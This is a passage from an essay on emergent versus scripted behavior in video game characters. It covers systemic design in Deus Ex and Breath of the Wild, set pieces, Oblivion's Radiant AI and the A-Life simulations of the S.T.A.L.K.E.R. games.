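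Shin said that KataGo's weakness may be that it is "too perfect" and takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. A human giving a handicap would often try a dubious move and hope the opponent made a mistake. A well-prepared opponent with a lead could count on KataGo not to change its behavior near defeat. Still, Shin said he couldn't be sure of beating it consistently on the same terms.

Developers therefore still have to repair exploits when agents learn, but the repairs are different. They have to supply examples, retrain the agent and look for what the new version gets wrong, because they can't just add a rule for rings and restart the program. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to search for situations in which a trained policy fails, without training an attacker for each one. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the defender keep learning while opponents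 look for weaknesses. In a commercial game, that would stop players from relying on an old trick, but the designer would no longer be able to predict how the characters would behave from one week to the next.

### When players like an exploit

Players don't want studios to remove every exploit. The Escapist's *Skyrim bucket robbery is a testament to player creativity* denies that the trick is cheating and describes the smug pleasure of leaving with a full haul. Getting the bucket onto the shopkeeper's head may take several attempts, and the failures are funny too. Steckly uses the same trick as an example of manipulation so easy that the character looks stupid. Both descriptions seem right, since the player enjoys the trick but stops believing in the shopkeeper, at least for a moment.

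A writer for Kill Screen remembers *Morrowind*, an earlier game in the same series, as a place where the rules would break if you tested them often enough. He dropped his gold to clear a bounty for free, and sold worn lockpicks and bought them back as new. He learned some of the tricks from cousins. By his account, one glitch let overloaded characters move, and the developer made it an official rule two games later. Designers who build worlds from general rules often welcome such combinations.

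Whether a trick needs fixing depends largely on what it replaces. The bucket lets a player skip paying for goods, and shopping is a small part of *Skyrim*'s appeal. A safe spot that works on every ogre replaces the fights that the designer spent two years building. If Steckly is right that players choose the surest method even when it bores them, they will stand on the rock even though they don't have to, so the fact that it's optional is no reason to leave it alone. The case for a repair is stronger still in a competitive game, where a player who uses a trick spoils the game for someone else.

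People who enjoyed an exploit write the articles praising it, while players who got bored and quit rarely write about it. A studio can get better evidence from its own records. Suppose players can kill ogres from a rock the ogres can't reach. If players do this once and then go back to fighting normally, the studio can leave the rock alone. If half of them kill every ogre this way and quit sooner than the others, the studio should give the ogres something to throw.

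## Rule-based worlds and scripted scenes

Players remember fights that no designer planned, even when every enemy in them behaved exactly as written. In Prima Games' *An interview with Damian Isla of Bungie*, Isla makes this point when asked how much of the enemies' behavior simply emerged. He answers that a lot of it is "not actually that emergent; it's very specifically designed". The fights emerged from that designed behavior, as when a grenade might go off just as somebody's shield failed and throw a crate into another enemy.

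Isla answers by separating emergent behavior from emergent situations. When the hungry prison guard robs a prisoner of an apple, the guard's behavior is emergent. When a guard investigates a noise, as he always does, and a burning beam falls on him, his behavior is authored and only the situation is emergent. Ben Sunshine-Hill's rant against emergence was about characters, so a developer could agree with all of it and still want fights like the ones Isla describes.

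Emergent situations make authored characters harder to write. The crates used as cover in the first *Halo* never moved, but in *Halo 2* explosions threw them about and filled open rooms with clutter as soon as a fight began. Enemies had to navigate around obstacles that kept moving, and Bungie let them vault over objects, climb onto them or smash them aside.

### Rules about properties

*Systemic design* means building a game from general rules that apply to all objects and characters, so that situations arise as the rules combine. Harvey Smith's lecture *The Future of Game Design* (2001) uses a bullet as an example. In older games, the code for a gun listed everything the gun could affect. If nobody had listed potted plants, bullets bounced off them. In the newer method, the bullet has properties such as ballistic damage, heat or electricity, and the game looks up what those properties do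 to whatever the bullet hits.

A designer could build the prison this way in three steps:

1. Give things properties. The canteen tables are flammable, the iron gate is conductive, and a metal tray is loud when it falls.
2. Write rules that mention only properties. Fire spreads to anything flammable within a meter, current flows through conductive things that touch, and a noise reaches anyone within its range.
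3. Apply the same rules to characters. A guard can burn, conduct electricity and hear.

Suppose the player sets fire to a table. The fire spreads across the canteen, and a guard runs from it and grabs the gate, which a torn cable has electrified. No designer connected the table with the cable. If the studio later adds a wooden bookcase, it will burn too once somebody marks it as flammable. With 20 weapons and 1,000 kinds of object, writing each relationship separately would take 20,000 entries. Grouping the weapons into five kinds of damage and the objects into ten materials reduces that to 50 rules.

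Smith's lecture shows how a character's behavior can move gradually from a script to a general rule. In the crudest version, birds fly up when the player steps inside an invisible circle. In a better one, they also fly up when a gun sends them a message to scatter. In the third, they react to any sudden noise, bright light or rapid movement, so the falling tray would scare them too.

The rules should be the same for characters as for the player. Smith, the lead designer of *Deus Ex* (2000), in which the player is a secret agent, criticized his own game for breaking this rule. Sounds reached guards as if there were no walls, while a different calculation muffled what the player heard. For example, if a falling tray was audible for 20 meters, a guard 15 meters away behind a closed door would hear it. If the game had counted the door as an extra 10 meters, he would not have. Players closed doors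 before doing anything noisy and felt cheated when it made no difference. For the sequel, the studio planned to let sound bounce off surfaces, with carpet absorbing some of it, and to use one calculation for everybody, so that players could judge what a guard would hear from what they heard themselves.

When characters have finer senses, the designer also has to tell the player more. The guards in *Thief*, a game about burglary, respond to light as well as sound, so the screen shows a gem that brightens as the player becomes easier to see.

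### Plans that nobody foresaw

Smith calls games like *Deus Ex* *immersive sims*. Their designers try to make players feel present in a detailed world, where players can experiment with the rules instead of choosing among prepared solutions.

One type of soldier in *Deus Ex* exploded when he died. The designers expected this to make players switch to a weapon with a longer range. A more traditional game would have made the explosion hurt only the player, but here it damaged whatever was nearby, like any other explosion in the game. Players worked out that they could open a locked safe by leading the soldier to it and killing him there. The developers had not foreseen this and were delighted.

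Smith also retells a player's story about *System Shock 2*. Out of ammunition and under attack from a mutant and a gun turret, the player used telekinesis to drag an explosive barrel through the turret's line of fire. The turret kept shooting as it always did and hit the barrel, and the explosion destroyed the turret and killed the mutant.

Designers do not welcome every such discovery. Players of *Deus Ex* found that they could stand on a mine attached to a wall. They climbed onto one, attached a second higher up, reached back for the first and repeated this until they were over the wall, outside the area the designers had planned for. Smith calls this undesirable and says the team might have limited the height if it had known. But some such accidents improve a game. *Emergence*, a course text from Chemeketa Community College, gives the example of dribbling in basketball. The original rules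 did not let players move with the ball, but nothing prevented them from passing to themselves.

Jesper Juul (2002), in *The Open and the Closed*, calls mine climbing "rule interaction" rather than emergence, because anyone can derive it from the rules. He reserves "emergence" for things like the teamwork that the shooter *Counter-Strike* demands, which is not obvious from its rules. He also objects to defining emergence by what designers failed to foresee, because a critic would then have to find out what Smith was thinking. Mine climbing still fits the broader meaning, since no rule mentions climbing with mines. But Juul's point is useful to a studio, because a tester could have found the trick from a list of the solid objects a player can attach to walls.

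Another solution to the critic's difficulty is Peter Cariani's theory, which Soler-Adillon recommends in *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent*. In this theory, an observer first writes down a model of a system and makes predictions from it. Whatever the model fails to predict is emergent relative to that model. A studio that recorded its expectations before each playtest could count its surprises without relying on anyone's memory.

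Some designers tried to produce useful surprises deliberately. Randy Smith was a designer on the first two *Thief* games and led the third, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Dark Futures Part 1*. Grand Text Auto (2003) listed him as the speaker of a talk on how to create emergence. The slides, *Practical Techniques for Implementing Emergent Gameplay* (2004), recommend adding indirect connections between a game's mechanics. Harvey Smith's lecture gives an example. A sensor switches on a streetlamp at dusk, and the light attracts crickets. Eventually their bodies cover the sensor, and the lamp stays on all day.

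### The chemistry engine in *Breath of the Wild*

Nintendo applied these ideas on a large scale in *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, an open-world adventure game. Three of its lead developers, Hidemaro Fujibayashi, Satoru Takizawa and Takuhiro Dohta, explained the design at the 2017 Game Developers Conference, two days before the game's release according to Game Developer.

Games commonly use a physics engine to calculate how things move. Dohta's team added a "chemistry engine", which he described as a "rule-based state calculator", according to Thumbsticks. The chemistry engine divides the world into elements, such as fire, water and ice, and materials, such as trees, rocks and the player. Three rules determine how these interact. An element can change the state of a material, so fire burns wood. An element can change another element, so water puts out fire. A material cannot change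 another material. The third rule keeps the system manageable, because the developers need to consider only pairs that include an element.

Characters also count as materials. Zelda Universe's *Ocarina's image* mentions that ice can freeze a Moblin, one of the game's enemies. Fujibayashi called this a move from "additive" to "multiplicative" design, in which objects respond to the player and affect each other. Players can work out solutions from everyday knowledge. Tom's Guide's *How Nintendo Reinvented Zelda for Breath of the Wild* gives the example of laying metal blocks end to end to carry an electric shock.

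The sequel, *Tears of the Kingdom*, has an ability called Ultrahand that lets players pick up objects and join them together. At first, some objects, including gates and cogs, were exceptions to the game's physics and followed fixed animations. Digital Trends quotes Nintendo's Takayama as saying that the clash between these objects and Ultrahand "caused daily problems". To fix this, the team made everything a physics object, so a gate became a piece of wood with a motor and a chain.

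### How a scripted scene works

Action games such as *Half-Life* and the *Call of Duty* series are known for *set pieces*, scenes whose events a designer has fixed in advance. To make a bridge collapse in front of the player, for example, a designer might place an invisible trigger 20 meters before it. When the player crosses the trigger, a soldier shouts, a helicopter appears two seconds later, and the bridge falls two seconds after that. A player who runs at 5 meters a second reaches the bridge just as it falls. The path is narrow and straight, so the player is almost certainly facing the bridge.

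A player who sprints at 8 meters a second is 12 meters past the edge when the bridge falls, and one who turns back to search a body misses the collapse. The designer can lock a door behind the player, slow him down, or delay the collapse until he is looking, but each of these takes away some of his freedom.

In return, the studio gets control over details that general rules would leave to chance. Alisha Thayer, who helped finish *Tomb Raider* (2013), describes one of its fights in a talk included in *Rules of the Game* by Rouse, Ekanayake and colleagues (2025). Fans rank the fight, against a giant called the Oni Stalker, among the best in the series. Its designers went through many versions to balance the music, visuals, voices, controller vibration, pacing and difficulty. "Milliseconds mattered," Thayer says. The script was so tangled that removing one connection could stop the whole sequence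 for no apparent reason. She wanted stricter standards, but they consistently slowed the designers down. When she later built tidy modules for another game, the designer who used them found it harder to get the fight he wanted. Thayer concluded that if a one-off scene works, the team should leave it alone.

Scripts tend to fail when the player does something unexpected. Shamus Young, a programmer and blogger, imagines a scientist who sees an intruder, runs through the next room into the hallway and calls a guard, who runs back to attack. This looks sensible on a first visit. But if the player has already killed the guard, the scientist screams at the guard's body. If the player blocks the door, the scientist runs straight at him. If the player follows the scientist, the guard runs past them both to the empty room before turning round.

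Young then builds the scene from general rules. Alarmed people without weapons run to the nearest ally who isn't alarmed yet, and they stop once they have alerted someone who is armed. Armed people go to where the enemy was last seen. With the first guard dead, the scientist may alert a colleague, and the two of them may reach different guards, who then approach the player from two sides in a pincer attack that nobody scripted. This is a thought experiment, and Young admits that the rules would sometimes produce bad choices.

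In one *Halo 3* scene, a script overrode behavior that already worked. A marine delivers an armed jeep to the player while two enemy vehicles chase him. One player complained that the marine spends five to ten seconds edging back and forth around an ordinary rock, under fire that would kill the player almost at once. The marine then climbs out and stands there yelling about the urgency, though marines following their normal rules would cooperate with the player. In another battle, the normal rules caused the problem. A player had parked his jeep where the enemy's main gun couldn't hit it and was firing from the back when a marine got into the driver's seat and drove them both into the fighting. The player who complained about the first scene agreed that a little careful scripting would have improved this one.

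### Emergence and progression

Juul draws a broader distinction between *games of emergence* and *games of progression*. In a game of emergence, a few rules combine to produce many different matches, as in chess. In a game of progression, the player meets challenges in a set order and has to perform the actions the designer planned. Juul's rule of thumb for telling them apart is to look at the guides players write. Games of progression have walkthroughs, which list every step, while games of emergence have strategy guides, which offer general advice.

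Most games mix rule-based worlds with scripted scenes. Soler-Adillon lists *Grand Theft Auto* among games of progression, while the 2004 slides use *Grand Theft Auto III* as their first example of emergence. Both classifications are reasonable, since the missions come in order and the city around them runs on rules. Juul found the same mixture in the online game *EverQuest*, where fighting follows general rules and quest-giving characters supply the personal stories.

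Penelope Sweetser and Wiles (2005), in *Scripting Versus Emergence*, compared the two approaches from the developer's side and the player's. Their comparison, with the cases above, comes out roughly like this:

| | Scripted scenes | General rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Grows with every scene | High at first, then low for each new object or room |
| Variety | What the designers prepared | Whatever the rules allow |
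| Pacing | Exact | Approximate |
| Testing | Scene by scene, including departures from the plan | Combinations too numerous to try |
| Replay | Little that is new | Different each time |

Sweetser and Wiles relied mainly on statements by developers, especially Harvey Smith, so their agreement with him is not independent evidence. Young's scientist and Thayer's giant are counterexamples to their claim that nothing unplanned happens in a scripted game.

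Smith says that general rules save time and money, while Young guesses that they take at least ten times as much programming as scripts. Both may be right, but about different games. Suppose a scripted encounter takes two weeks to make, while general rules take 40 weeks to write and then half a week per encounter. Ten encounters would take 20 weeks with scripts and 45 with rules. Rules would take less total time from the 27th encounter on, and 60 encounters would take 70 weeks with rules and 120 with scripts. A short game full of unique scenes therefore has little reason to use general rules.

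Pacing is harder to get from rules. Stern (2004), in *On the 'Beauty of Emergent Gameplay'*, relays Peter Molyneux's question, "how do you tell a linear story in a simulated world?" Molyneux, who was then making the role-playing game *Fable*, had no full answer. But rules can guarantee an outcome without a script. Juul points out that *Monopoly* has no rule requiring anyone to go bankrupt, yet somebody always does. *The Sims 2* combined the methods differently. According to *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006*, the game compared events in the household with short pieces of story its writers had prepared, and nudged events toward the pieces that fitted.

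Sweetser and Wiles recommend fixing the story and the objectives and leaving the player free within them. This can go wrong if the fixed part contradicts the rules. The plot of *Deus Ex* required an alarm to go off in a research lab, and even players who had spent most of the game becoming experts at disabling security could not stop it. Smith says players felt "completely robbed".

### Predictable rules, open combinations

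The successful examples suggest the hypothesis that systemic games work when each rule is predictable and only the combinations are left open. Fire always burns wood in *Breath of the Wild*, so players can plan around it. Guards who heard through closed doors spoiled plans in *Deus Ex*, and the gates that ignored physics spoiled them in Nintendo's game. The hypothesis also fits Smith's view that *Trespasser*, a game with an ambitious simulation, failed because it was too complex for the control and feedback it gave the player.

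Every rule that mine climbing used was simple and reliable, and players still got over the walls. Predictable rules let players plan, but they are not enough, because the designer still has to decide which plans to stop.

Nearly all the evidence comes from successful games and the people who made them. A systemic game with reliable rules that players found boring would count against the hypothesis, but its developers are less likely to give talks about it. A studio could test the hypothesis by building two versions of one level, one where wood always catches fire and one where it catches fire only when a hidden dampness value is low. If players invent as many plans in the second version as in the first, the hypothesis is wrong.

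It may also be harder to apply to characters than to objects. A player can see that a table is made of wood, but he can't see that a guard is hungry. Even if the rule about hunger is reliable, he can't plan around it unless the game shows him when a guard is hungry.

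## Oblivion and S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: what was promised and what shipped

Developers often cite two games when they argue that unforeseen behavior does more harm than good. *Oblivion* (2006) is a fantasy role-playing game by the American studio Bethesda, and *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: Shadow of Chernobyl* (2007) is a shooter by the Ukrainian studio GSC Game World. Both studios promised characters who would live their own lives whether or not the player was watching. The studios changed these characters before release, for several reasons. The usual account is that the characters ran wild during testing and had to be tamed, but some of the causes had nothing to do with that.

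### How Radiant AI worked

In 2004 and 2005, Bethesda promoted a system called Radiant AI. Its characters would follow schedules day and night, eat, sleep, and decide for themselves how to pursue their goals. Readers could imagine a hungry prison guard robbing a prisoner.

The released system was closer to the guard with the timetable. *What was Radiant AI, anyway?*, a detailed study that its author published on a blog in 2025, found that the characters did no planning and had no needs. Each character has a list of *packages*. A package sets an activity, such as eating or sleeping, and can carry a schedule and conditions. The software runs a package that fits the moment. In *Oblivion*, the prison guard's list might read:

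1. If the alarm has sounded, go to the gate.
2. From noon to half past, get some bread and eat it.
3. From ten at night until six, sleep in the barracks.
4. Otherwise, patrol the wall.

The second entry is a "Find" package, which tells a character to get something without specifying every step. If the only bread belongs to somebody else, the guard's behavior depends on a number called responsibility. He steals the bread if that number is below a certain value.

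A planner like the one in *F.E.A.R.* would have given the guard more options. If the bread were in a locked cupboard, the planner could have found the steps needed to reach it, which are taking the key from the cook and opening the cupboard. A Find package doesn't search for steps like these. The guard also has no hunger level that rises while he works. He eats at scheduled times, so missing lunch doesn't make him hungrier at supper.

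Responsibility is simple for a designer to set, since it is one number on one character, but its effects depend on the rest of the world and can spread to other characters. Suppose a designer gives a beggar a low value. Nothing happens as long as there is free bread in the street. Then another designer moves the bread without changing the beggar. The beggar steals from the baker, a guard catches him, and one of the three may die.

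### The murdered skooma dealer

The best-known story about Radiant AI concerns a dealer in skooma, an illegal drug in the game's world. The player was supposed to meet him during a quest, but testers found him dead. Addicts who could not pay for skooma had killed him to get it. Bethesda told this story about its own internal testing, so no outsider saw it happen.

The 2025 study concludes that the killing could have happened in testing but not in the released game. A Find package can send addicts after skooma, low responsibility lets them steal it, and the theft can turn into a fight in which the dealer dies. The characters don't have to crave a drug or plan a murder for this to happen. The story is easy to check because the system is this simple and its packages are in the files every buyer received. The study found that the shipped data rule the killing out.

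Other stories from the time vary in credibility. In one, testers told one character to rake leaves and another to sweep the paths, then gave each the other's tool, and one killed the other for the right tool. This needs only the same parts as the skooma story, though it too rests on an account of an internal test. In another, a hungry guard left town to hunt, the other guards went after him, and the townspeople looted the shops. A guard could leave his post for a meal, but a package would have sent him, not hunger. The looting is harder to believe, since every looter would have needed a package that sent him after goods and a responsibility low enough to steal them.

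FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an “enormous” investment* (2025) quotes Bruce Nesmith, the lead designer of *Skyrim*, on an incident he saw in *Oblivion*. He was talking to a character during the main story when a guard ran past the door behind them, chasing a deer and shouting "You can't get away with that!" The line was presumably written for criminals, and no rule stopped the guard from using it on an animal. This firsthand account is the best evidence among these stories, but the incident is also the most harmless. Evidence that emergence in *Oblivion* did serious damage has to come from the accounts of testing.

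### Whether Bethesda cut the system

Many players concluded that Bethesda had removed the interesting part of Radiant AI before release. An editor's note to Bitmob's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* (2010) credits the article with showing how the developers "neutered" the system. But Emil Pagliarulo, a designer at Bethesda, said the team removed no functionality and fixed problem cases one by one.

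Both descriptions can be accurate, because a studio can leave the code alone and change the data. To save the skooma dealer, a designer could raise the addicts' responsibility, put skooma where they can take it freely, or delete the package that sends them looking for it. After a few hundred such changes, the system can still produce all the behavior it could before, but it rarely does. Pagliarulo was defending his own studio's game, but players can test his statement with the editor Bethesda released for *Oblivion*. They can lower a character's responsibility, send him after somebody else's property and watch what happens.

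Bethesda had good reason to make such repairs even if the accidents were rare. Suppose a game's quests require 200 characters, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of dying in an unplanned fight. Over 30 in-game days, a player would lose about six of them on average, and only about one player in 400 would lose none. *Oblivion* protects many such characters by letting them fall unconscious instead of dying. This preserves the quests but makes the world less believable, because a character who gets up after being struck with an axe is obviously being kept alive for the plot.

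Bethesda also dropped the idea that characters might steal from the player. The player would usually not see the theft. He would come home, find his best sword missing and have no way of knowing whether a character had stolen it or a bug had removed it. A witness who described the burglar, or the sword for sale at a nearby shop, would have made the theft a small mystery, but designers would have had to write those clues.

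### What became of Radiant AI in *Skyrim*

*Skyrim* (2011) came from the same studio, and some players complained that it had no Radiant AI. Nesmith told FRVR that the system was deeper and more widespread in *Skyrim*, but that players stopped noticing it because it ran more smoothly. He made this claim "with or without evidence", as he put it, but the reasoning is sound. A baker who goes home at six looks the same whether a sophisticated system or a simple timer sent him, so players can tell that software is choosing his actions only when it chooses a strange one.

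If he is right, the famous stories are a poor sample for judging emergence. They are mostly about failures, because the successes looked ordinary. Critics who rely on them will overestimate the harm emergence did, and fans may overestimate how much freedom the characters had.

Nesmith's team also changed what the system did. In PC Gamer's *Skyrim's version of Radiant AI was developed from a drawing Todd Howard*, he recalls that Howard, who directed the game, took a napkin and drew a hero surrounded by houses and monsters. Howard explained that in *Morrowind* the hero acted on these things but they did not act back, and that in *Oblivion* they began to interact with each other a little. For *Skyrim*, he wanted them to respond to the player too.

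Nesmith and the designer Kurt Kuhlmann listed about 30 actions for the software to detect, such as stealing an item or killing someone. When one occurs, the game goes through a list of quests it might start, each with its own conditions. For example, after the player kills a man, the game can look up his relatives and send one of them to take revenge. If no quest's conditions hold, no quest starts. Nearly all of the listed actions made it into the game.

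This design is more authored than *Oblivion*'s, because the developers wrote each kind of quest and the game fills in who takes part. The player also notices it more easily, because he remembers killing the person whose relative now comes after him with a sword. But Nesmith reports surprises in *Skyrim* too. Enemies sometimes ran mid-fight to the treasure chest meant as the player's reward, took out a better weapon and attacked him with it.

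According to the 2025 blog study, about half of the packages in *Oblivion* have a schedule, compared with 25 percent in *Skyrim* and 6 percent in *Starfield* (2023). These shares don't prove that fewer characters keep regular hours, because the later games may have more packages in total. Still, the drop suggests that daily routines became a much smaller part of the developers' work on characters. This is compatible with Nesmith's claim that Radiant AI grew, because he mainly means the system that monitors the player.

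### How S.T.A.L.K.E.R. simulated characters out of sight

*S.T.A.L.K.E.R.* takes place in the Zone, the contaminated land around the Chernobyl power station, where mutants roam and scavengers called stalkers search for valuable artifacts. Before release, the game's developers promised in a GameSpot developer diary that characters would weigh up their enemies, retreat when the odds were bad, and flank or ambush as well as a human could.

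A system called A-Life gave the characters their independent lives. Dmitriy Iassenev, who built it, explained it a year after release in an interview with Champandard and Kumar (2008). Computers at the time could not run every character in the Zone in full detail, so A-Life had two modes. A character who is *online* moves, shoots, speaks and looks for cover like any other enemy in a shooter. A character who is *offline* has no animations or sounds and travels along a coarse map of routes.

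The software tracks the distance between the player and each character on the same level. Characters go online within a certain radius, usually about 150 meters, and go offline again when the distance grows. Characters on other levels always stay offline. Designers could change the radius for each level.

Offline characters could still fight. They took turns, and a formula with a random element decided the result. One might flee or die, or the two might never notice each other. This saved a lot of computing, but the results had to match those of online fights. Iassenev enjoyed watching a lone stalker fight six dogs online, where the stalker sometimes died quickly and sometimes killed them all. If stalkers won such fights far more often offline, they would start dying wherever the player went, and the player wouldn't know why.

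In early versions, the characters also completed quests of their own. Each wanted to uncover the mystery of the Zone, as the player does. A stalker would get an assignment from a dealer, walk to the area where an artifact might be, search for it, bring it back, trade it and take another assignment. Along the way he fought enemies and traded with friends. Unlike Tale-Spin, the game told the player about distant events through news, but it reported an event only if some character could have seen it or its consequences.

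The team planned to make characters need food and sleep, to add more kinds of quest, and to let characters solve the mystery before the player did. Iassenev once followed a stalker from level to level through the whole cycle of finding and selling an artifact. He regretted that this did not make it into the game.

GSC replaced the dealers' assignments with *smart terrains*, places such as a campfire or a faction's base that offer quests to stalkers. A stalker who takes a quest walks to the terrain, which then controls him for a while as he carries out the tasks available there, such as sleeping. Later he gets another quest and moves on. In effect, GSC moved much of the decision from the character to the place. A designer could now be fairly sure what stalkers would do at a campfire, but not which stalkers would come.

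Iassenev called this a simpler model and clearly preferred the earlier, more ambitious plan. He said a terrain that assigns sleep is "not the same thing" as a character who gets tired. He also advised other developers to use prototypes to avoid spending time on features that never ship.

### Two explanations for the changes

Andrii Verpakhovskyi, a designer on the game, later told Eurogamer a more dramatic version. According to VideoGamer's *Original Stalker A-Life was once so advanced that players were constantly outsmarted*, he said that Iassenev had built characters "smarter than an average human". They had the same senses as the player but kept winning in combat and at quests. Colleagues had trouble persuading Iassenev to leave the player room to have fun. Verpakhovskyi recalled that the studio thought the living world would do fine without the player.

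If this is right, the change had little to do with unforeseen behavior. The characters did what their programmer wanted, but too well. GSC had the same problem that Mick West had with his snooker opponent, and solved it for the same reason.

But Verpakhovskyi told the story long afterwards, and he joined when the team had only six months left to get the game ready, according to Gamernet's *Thugs and madmen*, an abridged copy of the Eurogamer interview. He could well have seen the final tuning of combat, but the team may have replaced the dealers before that. Iassenev did not mention in his interview that testers had complained about losing.

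Characters also don't need superior intelligence to beat the player at quests. Suppose 100 stalkers wander the Zone and each has an independent 1 percent chance of solving its mystery before the player does. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, and the player might learn of it from a news item. Making each stalker less clever would reduce that risk only a little, whereas a rule that characters can't solve the mystery would remove it.

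Another change doesn't fit Verpakhovskyi's explanation. Iassenev recalled a test with two unarmed enemies who both knew where to find guns and ammunition. They ran for the guns, found them empty and raced for the ammunition. The first to reach it sent the other into a panic and shot him. This could not happen in the released game, because GSC gave every character unlimited ammunition. That made the characters stronger, so the aim can't have been to let the player win. Iassenev did not give a reason, but perhaps the team wanted to prevent fights from ending with everyone out of bullets, which would have been hard for designers to foresee and dull to watch.

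### A-Life 2.0 and the limits of memory

GSC promised a successor, A-Life 2.0, for *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2: Heart of Chornobyl*, which came out in late 2024. The game's Steam page advertised a "life-simulating system". In an official FAQ, GSC said that factions and mutants would fight for living space, migrate, capture new places and retreat to safer ones.

Players saw little of this at launch. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Stalker 2 devs insist complex AI simulation of enemy patrols* described enemies who appeared out of nowhere, often right behind the player and already aware of him. Wandering groups were more likely to walk into toxic waste and die than to get into a fight. The writer had not seen any faction capture a place unless a script called for it. GSC replied that the system was in the game but had bugs, and that A-Life 2.0 was separate from the software that controlled fighting, so the team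 first had to work out which of the two was responsible for each complaint.

The studio's head, Ievgen Grygorovych, gave IGN a fuller explanation that December. A-Life 2.0 needed more memory and a much larger area around the player than the released game allowed, according to GamesRadar+'s *Stalker 2 director says she was as shocked as anyone*. Windows Central's *STALKER 2 devs explain why A-Life is broken, pledge to patch it* reports that GSC had reduced this area so that the game would run acceptably on PCs and both of Microsoft's current consoles, and that bugs made the result worse. Sameteem's *Stalker 2 dev GSC Game World explains for the first time*, a forum copy of the IGN interview, quotes Grygorovych as saying that the size of the area depended on how far out the game loads the world "with all the collisions". Beyond that distance, there are no solid walls or floors in memory, so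 a fully simulated character would have nothing to stand on.

The radius was tempting to cut because a smaller circle contains far fewer characters. A circle with a radius of 150 meters covers about 7 hectares. Halving the radius to 75 meters leaves a quarter of that area, and about a quarter as many characters if they are evenly spread. But a player running at 5 meters a second covers 75 meters in 15 seconds, and in open country he can easily see that far, so he may see characters appear as they switch to full detail.

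GSC could not reuse the old system either. In an interview with Edge (2025), the studio said the first A-Life suited small, separate levels and would not work on a large map without loading screens. The sequel therefore has an "A-Life Director", which generates possible clashes based on nearby lairs and creates the characters for them at the edge of the player's view. GSC called this "a forced solution" and said it would prefer a purely emergent simulation.

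GSC cut the simulation because it lacked the memory to let characters do enough, not because they did too much, and it used a more directed method to compensate. The decision partly reflected the studio's priorities, since it could have spent less memory on scenery or supported fewer machines. Grygorovych also had a reason to blame hardware, because some players had accused the studio of false advertising after it removed the mention of A-Life from the Steam page.

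### After the patches

GSC has been repairing A-Life 2.0 ever since. In December 2024, patch 1.1 fixed a bug that had kept characters from existing offline, according to GamingBolt's *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2*. Without that mode, characters couldn't do anything away from the player, so we can't tell from the launch version whether players would have liked the system GSC designed. The same patch stopped enemies from appearing behind the player and made groups attack others to gain territory.

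Patch 1.5, released in 2025, went further. DSOGaming's *STALKER 2 Update 1.5 Released, Packs Over 300 Fixes, Adds Modding Support*, summarizing GSC's notes, reports that all characters now continue to move about, work and survive out of sight, and that the player may meet the same stalker again later. The Director now creates characters farther away instead of at the edge of view. PC Gamer's *Stalker 2's 1.5 mega-patch just dropped and GSC says A-Life is back* adds that mutants no longer return moments after the player clears their lair. This matters for planning because a player has no reason to make a place safe if the game refills it right away.

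Faction control of territory took longer to fix. The notes for update 1.7, collected by krezzin in *The Changelog Heap*, list fixes that let factions expand their control. Patch 1.1 was already supposed to do something similar, so the earlier repair had probably not worked well.

Update 2.0 followed on August 20, 2026. GSC Game World's *Update 2.0 Back to the Zone* lists more than 500 bug fixes and says that A-Life now simulates more believable behavior. A French translation of the notes, Gamewave's *STALKER 2 : MàJ 2.0, le patch notes et toutes les nouveautés* (2026), explains that the studio sees the Zone as a lonely place, not a permanent gunfight, and wants encounters to result from stalkers and mutants going about their business. Characters have more places to go, and they compete for more campfires and bus stops. Stalkers also loot the dead all the time instead of only when the player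 is there to see it.

That last change affects the player even when he doesn't see it happen, because he may arrive at a battlefield and find the bodies already stripped. He can probably work out why, since he will have seen stalkers loot bodies elsewhere, but he would have had more trouble explaining a stolen sword in *Oblivion*.

The bugs fixed in update 2.0 suggest that switching characters between offline and online remained difficult. After an emission, a deadly storm that forces everyone indoors, some characters could not leave their shelter until the player came near. At one site, characters died the instant the player approached, and another site could produce a huge number of people. Testers can easily miss faults like these because they have to approach the right place at the right moment to trigger them.

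Even after the update, Insider Gaming described A-Life as not yet delivered in full. Its later interview with GSC's leaders, *How STALKER 2’s Development Shifted Post-Launch*, reports that players still want A-Life to go deeper. It also reports that the update and an expansion released with it brought the largest jump in players since launch, but the update changed the weather, graphics and weapons too, so the jump is weak evidence about A-Life.

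Most of the evidence for the repairs comes from GSC's own patch notes. A simple independent test would be to note the names and positions of 50 stalkers, walk away, return after an in-game day and count how many still exist and have plausibly moved. Patch 1.5 added support for player-made mods, which may let researchers examine the game's data as the 2025 study did for *Oblivion*.

### Control, legibility and hardware

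The changes sort roughly as follows.

| Change | Likely main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Oblivion*: thefts and killings fixed case by case | Control | Pagliarulo's statement |
| *Oblivion*: no theft from the player | Legibility | What the player would have seen |
| *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.*: smart terrains replace the characters' own quests | Control | Iassenev's account of a simpler model |
| *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.*: weaker opponents | The player's chance of winning | Verpakhovskyi's recollection |
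| *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.*: unlimited ammunition | Unknown, perhaps control | Iassenev gives no reason |
| *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2*: smaller simulated area and the Director | Hardware | GSC's statements |

Only the changes made for control directly support the premise that unforeseen behavior does more harm than good, and they don't fully establish it. Bethesda and GSC removed particular outcomes that broke quests or took the story away from the player, but they kept a good deal of other unforeseen behavior. *Oblivion*'s guards still chased deer, and nobody scheduled which stalkers would meet at a campfire.

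A change made for legibility suggests a different remedy. An unplanned burglary might be good for a game if there is a witness, but one that the player can't understand is bad even if a designer spent months planning it.

The hardware case is the weakest support for the premise and perhaps the most misleading. Players complained that *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2* had too little emergent behavior, although its broken launch looks like a failure of emergence. GSC then spent almost two years trying to add more, partly because it had advertised the feature and partly, by its own account, because it wanted the game to work that way. This doesn't prove that the result was worth the money, but it does show that emergent behavior takes memory and programmers' time, in addition to causing the quest-character deaths that developers usually mention.

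## Emergent bugs in Dwarf Fortress and Elite Dangerous

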